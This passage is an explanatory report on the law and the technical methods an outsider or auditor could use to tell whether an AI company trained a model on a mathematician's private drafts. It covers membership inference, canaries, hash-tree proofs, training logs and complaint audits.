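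Commentators disagree about what that version would do. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) points out that companies would still have to apply a balancing test, weighing their interests against those of the people affected, who would keep their right to object. *AI* (2026), by the privacy group noyb, argues that AI companies would almost automatically win that test, even for chats people wrote long ago, and that the added safeguards only repeat existing duties. The balancing test would remain, but objections would probably become harder to win once the law itself named AI training as a legitimate interest. The article covers AI model development in general, so it would help a company train an internal model as much as a public one. It is not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

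### Trade secrets and confidentiality

Trade secret law fits internal use well, because a company can break it by using a secret wrongfully, even if it never discloses the secret. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner must show that the information has economic value because others do not know it, and that the owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner must also show that the company obtained the information improperly or used it in breach of a duty. EU law has similar requirements.

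Many theorems would fail the first part. An unpublished way to break an encryption scheme or speed up a widely used algorithm clearly has economic value while it stays secret, but a proof about non-sofic groups may have no commercial value, even if it is very important to its author's career. English law may protect pure mathematicians better, because a claim for breach of confidence does not require the secret to be commercial. The claimant must show that the information was confidential, that they shared it in circumstances that created a duty of confidence, and that the recipient misused it.

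Pasting a secret into a chatbot under consumer terms weakens a trade secret claim. The company may let staff or contractors read the chat, which makes it harder for the user to argue that they took reasonable steps to protect the secret. If training is on, the user has also agreed to the use they would later complain about. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court said that people lose their property right in a trade secret if they disclose it to others who have no duty to keep it confidential. Turning training off helps with the consent problem, but it does not make consumer terms a confidentiality agreement. A single chat would not necessarily end the secret's protection against others, such as someone who stole it from the mathematician's laptop, but a defendant would certainly bring it up.

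A business account with a confidentiality clause is much safer for the customer, because the company has agreed to limits on what it may do with the material. The customer would still have to prove that the company used the material. Independent discovery is a complete defense, and a company whose models solve hundreds of open problems can claim it very credibly.

### Copyright

Copyright protects the text of the drafts from the moment the mathematician writes it. US copyright law excludes ideas, methods and discoveries, so the mathematician cannot own the lemma through copyright, and a company does not infringe by publishing the same theorem in different words. It may have infringed earlier, when it copied the drafts to train its model.

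*Bartz v. Anthropic* shows that keeping such internal copies can be expensive. Three authors sued Anthropic for copying their books to develop Claude. Anthropic had bought and scanned many print books, but it had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and kept them in a central library. According to a summary on JD Supra, Judge William Alsup ruled on June 23, 2025, that training on the books was fair use, a defense that allows some copying without permission. But he ruled that Anthropic could not claim fair use for building a permanent library from pirated files, even for its own use and whether or not it trained on a particular file.

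Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to destroy any models. The settlement covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office within certain deadlines. Few mathematicians register unfinished drafts, and without early registration they cannot claim the fixed statutory damages that made the case expensive for Anthropic.

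The ruling helps the mathematician less than the size of the settlement suggests, because a company that receives drafts from their author has not pirated them. If the terms allow training, the company also has permission to make the copies it needs. The mathematician has a stronger case if the company had no permission, or kept the drafts after its permission ended. Courts are also more cautious about fair use when a work is unpublished, because authors normally decide when their work first appears.

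Releasing a model could affect the fair use defense, since courts consider whether the copying harms the market for the original. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, but he thought authors could win if they showed that a model would flood the market with competing works. That is harder to show for a model the public cannot use, although a company can still publish the model's output.

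### How the mathematician would fare

If the mathematician is a consumer with training turned on, there is little to sue over, although someone in the EU, such as Thom in Dresden, could still object to future training. With training turned off, the mathematician could sue if the company trained any model on new drafts, but the damages would be small. The mathematician could also report the company to the FTC, but the agency doesn't have to act.

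Business terms give much better protection, but if the mathematician works in a university's account, the contract is with the university, which would normally have to bring any claim. The university might not want to spend years in court over a theorem that made it no money. In the EU, the company would usually be handling personal data on the university's behalf. If the company trained its own model on that data without authorization, it would be responsible for that use under the GDPR, and the mathematician could complain to a regulator without waiting for the university.

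The mathematician in the invented case is a collaborator, so their legal position depends almost entirely on the research agreement. A contract claim based on the release-only pledge would probably fail. The mathematician might instead argue that the wording misled them into sharing the drafts, but they would have to prove that they reasonably relied on that impression. The result would be different if a separate clause restricted the drafts to the research program, because training an internal model for other purposes would breach that clause. The clause could also support a trade secret claim if the method had commercial value.

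Benchmark authors who work through an intermediary, as the FrontierMath contributors did, are worse off. Courts can enforce a spoken agreement like the one between Epoch AI and OpenAI, but Epoch AI would have had to prove the terms. The contributors would first have had to show that the agreement was meant to benefit them.

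## Can an outsider detect that a model was trained on their work?

An outsider can rarely tell from a single document whether a model was trained on it, even with good access to the model. Detection is more likely if they have many comparable texts or planted a random string in the work beforehand. But these tests require access to the model, which outsiders do not have if it is internal-only. The mathematician in the invented case would have only the published proof, and its resemblance to the drafts would usually be weak evidence that the model was trained on them.

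### How membership inference works

Membership inference means testing a model to judge whether a given text was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) sets out the standard version, in which the tester can query the model but cannot look inside it.

The simplest test uses the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. For a text of *n* tokens, the loss is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each token in turn:

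loss = −(1/*n*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

Training reduces a model's loss on its training examples, so texts with a lower loss are on average more likely to be among them, as *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) explains. If a model gives every token of a draft a probability of 1 in 10, its loss on the draft is about 2.30. If the probability rises to 1 in 8, the loss falls to about 2.08.

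A low loss is weak evidence of training by itself, because any good model predicts a textbook definition well. The tester therefore compares the model's loss on the disputed text with its loss on similar texts it did not train on, or with the loss of a reference model that did not train on the disputed text. If the loss is below this baseline by more than some threshold, the tester flags the text.

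Researchers report two rates for such a test. The true-positive rate is the share of training texts that the test correctly flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other texts that it wrongly flags. Loosening the threshold for flagging a text raises both. Many studies also report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For someone who wants to accuse a company, the most important measure is the true-positive rate when the false-positive rate is very low.

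### What the tests can detect

Early tests of whether a language model had been trained on a given text seemed to work well, partly because researchers used articles from before the model's training cutoff as the training texts and articles from after it as the comparison. The two groups differed in topic and wording, so a test could separate them without detecting training.

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) removed most of this difference by drawing both groups of texts from the same sources. They ran five tests on models with up to 12 billion weights, and the AUC stayed below 0.6 in almost every field. The models had seen most texts only about once, among a vast number of others. The texts outside the training data also overlapped with it. In arXiv papers from that group, an average of 39% of the seven-word sequences appeared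 somewhere in the training data.

In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) examined a test meant to detect whether a model had trained on a text. The test had reached an AUC of about 0.7 on old and new Wikipedia articles. They replaced the old articles with other old articles that the model had never trained on, and the AUC was still 0.7, which suggests the test was detecting the articles' age rather than whether the model had trained on them.

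Stronger tests perform better but need far more computing. For each text, the tester trains many reference models, some with the text and some without it, and checks which group's losses the disputed model's loss fits better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. When they trained models in the usual way, with one pass over the data, the test's AUC never reached 0.7. In one experiment, half of the candidate texts had been used in training, as had 713 of the 1,000 that the test flagged most strongly. The result for an individual text could change with the random order of the training data.

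*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on low false-positive rates. The researchers repeated one stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. The institute's own version of the model had trained on the same data without these insertions, which made it an almost perfect reference model.

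Training on a document once usually left a trace. When the model had not seen the documents before, the inserted one gained more probability than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. But the trace was too small to identify many individual documents. The main test detected 3.8% of the inserted documents at a false-positive rate of 1%. It detected 0.19% at a rate of 0.1%, hardly better than flagging documents at random. A version that adjusted for the noise in each document's score detected 8.8% and 2.9% at the same two rates.

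A positive result from the main test is therefore weak evidence. If 5% of the suspected documents were in the training data, only 17% of the documents the test flagged would have been in it. An outsider would normally do worse, because nobody outside the company has a copy of its model trained identically but without the disputed document.

Training is easier to detect when the model has seen a paper more than once. For arXiv papers, the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 6% after one exposure to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight, although the rates for repeated papers come from only about 100 pairs each. When Banaei's team trained on a paper's LaTeX source but tested the text of its PDF, the effect was only about a third as large. The mathematician should therefore keep the exact text that went to the company.

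Benchmark authors may find it easier than other outsiders to detect that a model was trained on their work. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 tests on OLMo 2 models, and the best reached an average AUC of only 0.68. But on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the more effective tests averaged 0.88, compared with 0.57 for mathematical text from the web. Repetition did not explain the gap. GSM8K problems are short and very uniform, however, so research problems like those in FrontierMath might be harder to detect.

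### Pooling many texts

Dataset inference tests whether a model was trained on a whole collection of texts, such as one author's work. Each text adds a little evidence, and combining them averages out some of the random variation between texts.

In the method Maini's team proposed, the writer supplies a suspect set of texts the company may have trained on and a comparison set it could not have trained on, such as unpublished drafts. The tester splits each set in half and runs many membership tests on the first halves to learn which work for this kind of writing. The tester then combines those tests into one score, applies it to the second halves, and checks whether the suspect and comparison texts' scores differ by more than chance would explain. In experiments on models with known training data, about 1,000 passages were enough, and there were no false positives.

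Banaei's team found that the inserted document gained, on average, 0.022 more than its partner in log-probability per token. This difference had a standard deviation of 0.031, so one pair showed very little. Pooling works because averaging over 13 pairs reduces the random variation to 0.031 / √13, or about 0.0086, which makes the effect more than two and a half times as large as the variation. The team calculated that 13 pairs would be enough to detect training 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. With a published earlier checkpoint as the reference model, which is closer to what an outsider might have, the tester would need 87 pairs.

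All this depends on the two sets being comparable. When Banaei's team compared 13 arXiv papers that the model had not trained on with posts from the question site Stack Exchange, the test wrongly reported training more than 99.9% of the time. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that even differences in topic between blog posts caused many false positives.

Results outside controlled experiments have been poor. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) used three methods to check whether models had trained on particular datasets, mostly benchmarks. Only 201 of the 335 checks gave the right answer. The paper concludes that statistical tests cannot yet replace open records of where training data came from.

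The mathematician would struggle to find a good comparison set. Later drafts are more polished than earlier ones, and someone who gave the company every draft has none left to compare. A colleague's paper in the same field might not work either. In the experiment by Banaei's team, training on other arXiv papers raised the probability of unseen arXiv papers more than including a paper in the data raised its own probability. A model recently trained on many fluid dynamics papers may therefore assign a higher probability to an unpublished draft on the subject, even if it has never seen the draft.

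### Why a positive result may not prove training

In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual tests cannot prove that a commercial model trained on someone's data. To be convincing, an accuser must show that the test would seldom give a positive result if the company had left the text out. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model many times without the text and count the false positives. An outsider does not have the training data or the method, and repeatedly retraining a large model would be far too expensive anyway.

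Testers therefore estimate the false-positive rate from other texts, which again raises the problem of finding comparable ones. Zhang's team point out that even an author's unpublished alternatives can mislead. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because her choice also determined which name appeared in the reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan sites in its training data.

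This objection is weaker for private drafts, which have no fan sites. But a draft can still influence public text if its author gives a talk about it or a co-author uses the same lemma in a published paper. The mathematician also cannot assume that the drafts they shared are a random sample of everything they wrote.

Banaei's team reported low false-positive rates, but the team controlled the training and knew which documents were in it. In a dispute with a company, the accuser doesn't control the training or know which documents were used, so those rates do not refute this argument.

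Zhang's team accept three kinds of evidence. The first is getting the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage, which is unlikely for a draft it saw only a few times. The second is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in word choice throughout a text. They cite work that detected watermarks when as little as 5% of the training text carried them, but one person's drafts would be a far smaller share of a large model's data. The third, a canary, is the most practical for an individual.

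### Planting a canary

A canary is a random string planted in data so that someone can later test statistically whether a model was trained on it. Suppose the mathematician makes a list of 1,000 random strings in the same format, draws one at random, and adds it to a draft before submission. They keep the other 999 secret and give a colleague a sealed copy of the list with the chosen string marked, so that nobody can accuse them of choosing the string after seeing the results. When the company's model is ready, someone measures its loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks the strings from lowest loss to highest.

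If the model did not train on the draft, nothing about the model depends on which string the mathematician drew. Each of the 1,000 strings was equally likely to be the planted one, so the planted string ranks first with probability 1 in 1,000. More generally, the planted string ranks in the top *k* of *N* strings with probability *k*/*N*, so it would rank in the top ten by chance 1% of the time. This holds however the model behaves and whatever else it trained on, which is why Zhang's team consider the test sound.

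The 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm applies to one test of one model. Someone who tests 20 checkpoints and reports only the strongest result has up to a 2% chance of a false alarm. The 1 in 1,000 figure is also not the probability that the company is innocent, which depends on how likely it was, before the test, that the company had trained on the work.

Planting the same string many times makes it more likely to rank highly if the model trained on it, and doesn't change the false-positive rate. But it may take a lot of repetition. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) hid made-up sequences in books and trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on them. Sequences repeated 100 times were undetectable, while sequences of 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times gave an AUC of 0.748. Larger models generally memorize more easily, but few mathematicians would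 put the same string in their drafts hundreds of times.

Planting several strings can make the evidence stronger even if none of them ranks first. Suppose the mathematician puts one string in each of ten drafts, drawing each from its own list of 1,000. If the model did not train on the drafts, each string has a 10% chance of ranking in the top 100 of its list, and the chance that at least five do is about 1 in 600. The mathematician should choose these thresholds before seeing the ranks, because it is easy to find an impressive pattern afterward.

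A missing canary does not show that the company left the draft out of training, because the company may have removed the canary unintentionally. Software that removes duplicates may delete a string that appears many times, and a quality filter may discard it as gibberish. A tool that masks personal information may misclassify it as an account number. If the company trains on a summary or paraphrase of the draft, the string will probably disappear while the lemma remains.

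Researchers have tried to make canaries harder to remove. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes planting slightly different versions of a sequence, which a search for exact duplicates would miss. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) uses canaries that steer a text toward particular topics, and reports an AUC above 0.86 even after a full paraphrase. Steering would be easier in a news article than in a proof, where the author has less freedom to change the subject.

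### When nobody outside can query the model

None of these tests works from a published paper alone. Most need the probabilities that the model assigns to a text. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) needs only text that the model generates, but the tester still has to question the model. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) also does without probabilities, but it requires fine-tuning the model on part of the disputed data. An outsider can neither question nor fine-tune an internal-only model.

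The mathematician could test the company's public models instead. A negative result would provide almost no evidence about the internal model. Even if the public chatbot was distilled from that model, distillation can pass on a skill without the canary. A positive result would show that the draft had reached at least one of the company's models, though not necessarily the one that wrote the proof.

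A canary would still be useful if a court or the company allowed an independent expert to run the test. The expert would need only the model's loss on 1,000 short strings, so the company would not have to hand over its weights. Maini's team had a similar arrangement in mind for dataset inference, in which a trusted third party could see the model's loss. Without that permission, an outsider can only compare the published proof with the drafts.

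### What a similar proof can show

A resemblance is stronger evidence of training if it would be unlikely in a model that had never trained on the drafts. Zhang's team use this reasoning for copied text. A news article can continue in countless ways, so a model that reproduces a long continuation exactly has almost certainly seen it. A match between proofs is weaker evidence because a proof has fewer possible continuations. Every step must be correct, and there may be only a few workable routes to the theorem.

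Bayes' rule shows how much a match should change someone's mind:

odds of training after the comparison = odds before × (chance of the match if the model trained on the drafts / chance of the match if it did not)

Suppose that, before anyone reads the published proof, there is a 5% chance that the model trained on the drafts. The percentages in this example are invented.

| Result of the comparison | Chance if the model trained on the drafts | Chance if it did not | Resulting probability of training |
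|---|---|---|---|
| Both use a key step that published papers suggest | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Both use an odd construction that appears in no published paper | 20% | 0.1% | 91% |
| The odd construction is only in the drafts | 80% | 99.9% | 4% |

In 1,000 cases like the one in the first row, the model would have trained on the drafts in 50, and 30 of those would produce the match. Of the 950 cases where it hadn't trained on the drafts, 285 would also produce the match. So only 30 of the 315 matches, or about 10%, would come from training. The similarity that Thom pointed out is closer to this row than to the second, because published theorems lead toward the same step.

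The high probability in the second row depends heavily on the starting estimate. If the initial chance of training were only 0.1%, perhaps because the mathematician had opted out and the company had a good record, the same match would raise it to just 17%. Reasonable people could therefore disagree about what the same resemblance shows, especially when the company has not revealed its training dates.

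How the mathematician finds the match also matters. Suppose they compare 50 odd details, each with a 0.1% chance of matching by coincidence. The chance of at least one coincidental match is then about 5%. If the chance of finding a match that really came from training stays at 20%, the probability that the model was trained on the drafts, given a match, falls from 91% to about 20%. The mathematician would have a stronger case if they listed the drafts' most distinctive features before reading the company's proof.

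The most revealing features are those a correct proof does not need, such as an unnecessary detour or a harmless mistake. They are better evidence than an elegant lemma because an independent author has no mathematical reason to repeat them. A company gains little by pointing to differences, since the absence of the drafts' oddities lowers the probability only from 5% to 4% (third row).

A mathematician could also create such a feature deliberately. Many proofs need a sufficiently small constant whose exact value doesn't matter. The mathematician could pick the value at random from 1,000 suitable ones and record the choice before submitting the draft. If the company's proof then used the same value at the same point, the chance of coincidence would be at most 1 in 1,000, by the same reasoning as for a canary, and nobody would have to query the model. This idea is untested and would probably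 miss most cases, since a model that had learned the method could easily choose its own constant.

Even a convincing match would not show whether the draft influenced the proof through training, a lookup or an employee's prompt, because the published proof would look the same in each case.

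## What would a company have to show to prove that it did not use someone's data?

Only the company has the records that could show whether the mathematician's drafts are connected to the model that proved the conjecture. The statement "We did not train on your work" combines four claims, any of which can be false while the other three are true.

| Claim | How it could be false | Evidence the company would need |
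|---|---|---|
| The record of training data is complete | A researcher trained on a folder that nobody logged | Logs that the training software writes automatically, fixed before the dispute began |
| The model came from that data and no other | The company logged one dataset and trained on another | Repeats of training steps, or a proof tied to the model's weights |
| Neither the work nor anything derived from it is in the data | The data includes a summary of the drafts | A search for close matches, and records of how the company made each synthetic example |
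| Every relevant model is covered | The company checked its chatbot but not its research model | A list of all models and training runs, compared with the use of its chips |

A company that kept good records from the start could support all four claims fairly well, but it could not prove them mathematically for a leading model. The available proofs are too slow, and none can rule out training on a paraphrase of the data.

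### Records that nobody can quietly change

An audit would depend mostly on data lineage, the record of what each dataset and model was made from. Data-preparation software records which files went into each job and which came out. Training software records which datasets a run used and which checkpoint it started from. An auditor can follow these records backward from a checkpoint to the original chats and documents. In the invented case, an auditor might trace the research model back to a set of practice problems, then to a summary, and finally to the drafts.

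These notes take up little space, and engineers need them anyway to remove a faulty dataset or repeat a failed run. The harder part is getting every team to use the logged system every time, even for a quick experiment. A company can't reliably fill in missing notes later. If it removed account details from chats two years ago and kept no link to the originals, it can trace the data back only as far as the anonymous text.

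Taken literally, "anything derived from it" may be too broad for a company to rule out. Suppose a company trained an old model on one of the drafts, then used that model to generate training examples for its successor. Everything the successor writes derives from the draft to some tiny degree. A company that has trained on someone's chats, and also trains on its own models' output, probably can't truthfully say that its newest model is in no way derived from those chats. But it can say how the two are connected. A summary of the drafts in last month's training data matters much more than a general-purpose model four generations back that was trained on them.

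The company could also edit its data record after a complaint arrives. It can rule this out with a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the record without revealing it. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, often 32 bytes long. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, so if the company publishes the record's hash when training ends, it can't later substitute a different record without anyone noticing. This takes almost no effort, but it doesn't show that the original record was accurate.

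### Proving absence from a billion records

A company can also use hashes to prove that a particular text is missing from a dataset, without showing anyone the dataset. Suppose the training data has a billion records. The company hashes each record and sorts the hashes in numerical order. It then hashes the sorted entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash, called the root, is left. This structure, called a hash tree, has about 30 levels, because 2³⁰ is roughly 1.07 billion. The company publishes the root.

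The mathematician hashes a draft and sends the company the result. If the draft were one of the records, its hash would have a definite place in the sorted list. To show that it isn't there, the company reveals two neighboring entries, one smaller than the draft's hash and one larger. For each, it also supplies the 30 hashes that combine with that entry on the way up the tree. The mathematician repeats the calculations, checks that both lead to the published root, and confirms from the two paths that the entries are next to each other. The size of the proof is:

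2 entries × 30 hashes × 32 bytes = 1,920 bytes

The two entries themselves bring it to 1,984 bytes, so the whole proof takes up less than 2 kilobytes.

The proof works only if the list is sorted. A dishonest company could put the draft's hash in the wrong place and then show the two neighboring hashes it should have been between. An auditor therefore has to check the order of the whole list once, which is easy because a billion hashes take up only 32 gigabytes.

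The bigger limitation is that the proof rules out only an exact copy. Hash functions give similar texts unrelated hashes, so changing one comma, removing the formatting or splitting the draft into two records would change where it appears in the list. The company could instead hash every overlapping passage of 50 words, which would reveal a copied paragraph inside a longer record. With a thousand passages per record, the tree would have about 40 levels, and the proof would still take only about 2.6 kilobytes.

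None of this can rule out a paraphrase of the draft. The paraphrase's hash could be anywhere in the list, and the mathematician can't calculate it without having the paraphrase. The company could give a valid proof that the draft is absent even if another record restates its key lemma in different words.

### Connecting the data to the model

A company could commit to a dataset that excludes the person's data, then train on a different one. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would supply training data, considers a developer who trains first on its own scraped text and then on the trust's data. It suggests checking for this with proof of learning, a method from Jia and colleagues. The developer saves encrypted checkpoints during training and records which data it used between them. A verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training that should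 lead to the next, and rejects the proof if the result differs too much from the saved checkpoint. Repeating every interval would mean training the whole model again, so a verifier would normally check only a sample.

Sampling is much more likely to catch a large hidden dataset than to catch a single draft. Suppose the verifier repeats each training step with 1% probability. A company that cheats on *k* steps escapes detection with probability 0.99ᵏ, which is less than 1% for 500 steps but 99% for one step. Training once on a short draft may take only one step. The verifier also has to allow for small differences between repeated calculations, and one draft among thousands of texts might change the weights by less than that allowance.

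*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "proof-of-training-data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a model. In one method, the developer commits in advance to the random seed, which determines the random choices in training. This stops the developer from later searching for choices that would make a false history look right. Another method uses the fact that models briefly overfit to text they have just trained on. If the declared history is true, each checkpoint should be unusually good at predicting the data it most recently trained on. These checks caught a wide variety of attacks, including every known attack on proof of learning.

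However, a company that wanted to hide the drafts could train on them along with everything it declared, and the declared texts would still show the expected overfitting. According to *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), such statistical checks have low detection rates for added data. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that the protocol from Choi's team also doesn't work when the developer doesn't know all the data before training starts, as in reinforcement learning. A company might well use expert mathematics in reinforcement learning.

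Liu and Sharma's own method records each training step as it happens, in a signed entry with a hash of the data and short fingerprints of the weights before and after the step. Their software links each entry to the previous one and reruns randomly chosen steps. A verifier can then ask whether the developer used or left out a particular text. Liu and Sharma tested the method on models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights. On the largest, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

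The method would still need an auditor inside the company, because a verifier must have access to the model and its training data to rely on it as evidence that a text was left out. The verifier also needs the model's exact starting state. If a run continues from an older model, as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run almost certainly did, the company would need a log for the older model too. The log matches exact text, so it has the same problem with paraphrases as the hash tree. The method's random checks could also miss a single dishonest step.

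### Zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware

A zero-knowledge proof would let a company prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data that went into it. The company could in principle prove that its weights came from a committed dataset while keeping both secret, but proving every training step takes far too long. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called Kaizen that needs about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image network. At that speed, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

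| Method | What it establishes | Model size | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (zero-knowledge) | The developer carried out each training step correctly | VGG-11, a small network by current standards | About 15 minutes per step |
| Sun and colleagues' method, as Liu and Sharma describe it (zero-knowledge) | The same | 10 million weights | Less than a second per step |
| Liu and Sharma's signed log | Which data each step used, subject to random checks | 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
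| Liang and colleagues' method (zero-knowledge) | How a finished model scores on chosen text | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the main operations |

Liang's team scaled its proof to a model with 13 billion weights by leaving out training. The company commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses some test text, and the company proves how well the model predicts it. Because the company commits first, it can't adjust the model to suit the test. But the proof covers only the model's behavior, so it can't show which data the model was trained on.

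This could still help a mathematician who planted a canary, because the company could prove the model's loss on the planted string and on the 999 alternatives without giving anyone the weights. At 131 seconds per string, this would take about a day and a half for a model with 13 billion weights. Leading models are much larger and would take longer. The company could also still commit to a different model from the one that wrote the mathematical proof.

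Secure hardware is a faster option. Such a chip has a secret key that its owner can't read. It hashes the program and data it loads, and signs an attestation that it ran that program on that data. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature. But the company owns the machines, and researchers have broken such protections on machines they had physical access to. Liu and Sharma's practical version needs no special chip, but it relies on an obfuscated program that they assume the developer can't alter or imitate.

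### Training runs the company does not declare

All these methods cover only the training runs that the company tells the auditor about. Someone could copy a checkpoint, train it on the drafts and leave that run off the list, and the log of the original run would still be complete and accurate.

Compute accounting is a partial answer. The auditor lists the company's AI chips, estimates how much work they did and compares the total with the work needed for the declared training runs and other jobs. A large gap suggests an undeclared run. This should work well for detecting the training of a leading model from scratch, which can occupy many thousands of chips for months.

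Training an existing model on one person's work takes very little computing. By a common rule of thumb, training needs about six operations per weight for each token of text. For a model with a trillion weights, 10 million tokens of drafts and rewritten drafts would need about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. If a company has 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, that is 1.5 seconds of their combined work. A 1% error in the company's computing records would leave about 14 minutes of combined work unexplained each day, enough to hide more than 500 such runs.

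Reinforcement learning is easier to notice. Suppose the company makes 1,000 tasks from the drafts, and the model attempts each one 1,000 times, writing 20,000 tokens per attempt. Generating the attempts and training on them would take all 100,000 chips more than an hour. That would stand out in one day's accounts, but perhaps not if the company spread it over a week.

The auditor can avoid much of this problem by starting with the published theorem and asking whether the drafts influenced the model that proved it. The auditor then has to trace only that model, the checkpoints it came from and any other models that supplied its training data or rewards, rather than every model the company ever trained. An undeclared run matters only if its results reached one of these. To check that the company has named the right checkpoint, the auditor can run it on part of the saved proof session and compare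 its token probabilities with the recorded ones, if the company kept them.

### Auditing one person's complaint

An auditor with access to ordinary records could do more to resolve a single complaint than any of the cryptographic methods. Thom asked OpenAI for much of what such an audit would need. The CyberSec Guru's version of his list also includes checking the retrieval, memory and serving logs for the sessions that produced the proof.

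Before the audit starts, the company should stop routine deletion of relevant records. The mathematician should give the auditor dated copies of the drafts and conversations, because the company may already have deleted its own copies. The audit could then have six steps.

1. The auditor checks the account settings. This means the full history of the training setting, the contract that applied and any feedback the mathematician sent, not just the current setting. Co-authors' accounts matter too, since they may have submitted the same lemma. If the settings allowed training, the company may have had permission, but the mathematician would still want to know whether the drafts influenced the proof.

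2. Retention logs show when the company stored, copied, de-identified and deleted each conversation. They should also show which programs read it. If none of the programs that prepare training data ever did, the rest of the audit will be much shorter. The auditor should note any gaps in the logs and not assume that nothing happened during them.

3. The company searches its datasets for the drafts, and the auditor supervises. Software looks first for shared sequences of words, then for passages with similar meaning. Because published papers on the same topic will also match, a specialist has to read the closest results. The search must include summaries, ratings, reinforcement learning tasks and private tests. To measure how well it works, the auditor can secretly add 100 paraphrases of other unpublished arguments to a copy of the data. If the search finds 95 of them, it would probably miss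 about 5% of similar paraphrases.

4. The auditor traces the checkpoint that wrote the proof back through every earlier version, noting the dates and datasets of each run. The same goes for reward models and for teachers that supplied training examples. The auditor also checks whether staff used the drafts as a test when choosing between checkpoints.

5. Retrieval logs and saved prompts show what the model could look up while it worked. The auditor searches them for the drafts and checks whether any employee had opened the mathematician's conversations.

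6. The auditor and a responsible company officer sign a finding. It lists the accounts, dates, datasets and checkpoints they examined, the measured error rate of the search and any missing records. The possible conclusions should include "we could not determine this" as well as yes and no.

Such an audit can be useful without being perfect. To use invented figures, suppose there was a 5% chance before the audit that the model had trained on the drafts, and that the audit would detect nine out of ten such cases. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.5%, though the audit would be less reliable if the company falsified its records. A signed finding would also be much easier to check than the one-sentence denial Thom received.

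Investigating each complaint would take a lot of work, including expensive specialists' time, though the company probably has much of the software for finding close copies because it already removes duplicates from its training data. It could reserve full audits for cases where a published result closely matches dated private work, and give everyone else a simpler check of their settings and retention logs.

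### Privacy, trade secrets and independence

De-identification protects users but makes their chats harder to find in an audit. As a compromise, the company could replace the account name with a code and give the key to a separate team that uses it only for complaints and deletion requests. The GDPR would still cover the coded data. If the company has already destroyed the link between accounts and chats, the auditor can search only by content.

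A content search also involves other people's conversations. Software can search them without showing them to anyone, and the auditor needs to read only the close matches. The mathematician should receive only the conclusion, because the matching texts may be someone else's unpublished work. The mathematician's own drafts need protection too. The people best able to recognize a disguised lemma may be working on the same conjecture, so the specialist should promise not to use the drafts and should disclose any competing research. The company should promise to use material from the complaint only for the audit.

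Companies have legitimate reasons to protect their methods. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses how outside evaluators could work inside AI companies. To protect trade secrets, it suggests supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work and limiting what they can take off-site. Under this proposal, companies could redact sensitive information from a report, but not findings that are merely unfavorable, and evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. A finding on one complaint could reveal very little, because an auditor could report finding no match in a dataset without disclosing its size or contents.

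A company may worry more about what happens after an unfavorable finding. The mathematician could ask a court for the audit report, so an investigation might produce the best evidence against the company. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on how to handle such demands. Without an agreement, a company's lawyers might reasonably prefer a short denial to an investigation.

The choice of auditor matters as much as the auditor's access. An auditor who depends on the company for future work has a reason to be lenient. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to control their own reports, disclose conflicts of interest and accept no payment that depends on the result. They also suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can join the company. For mathematical complaints, a professional society could choose the auditor, and companies could pay into a common fund. Even then, it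 might be hard to find people who understand both the proof and the training system and have no ties to an AI company.

### Could existing audits handle a complaint?

OpenAI's embedded assessments, the audits under the White House accord and the audits that Illinois will require from 2028 all focus on safety, and none is set up to check whether a company kept its promises about data.

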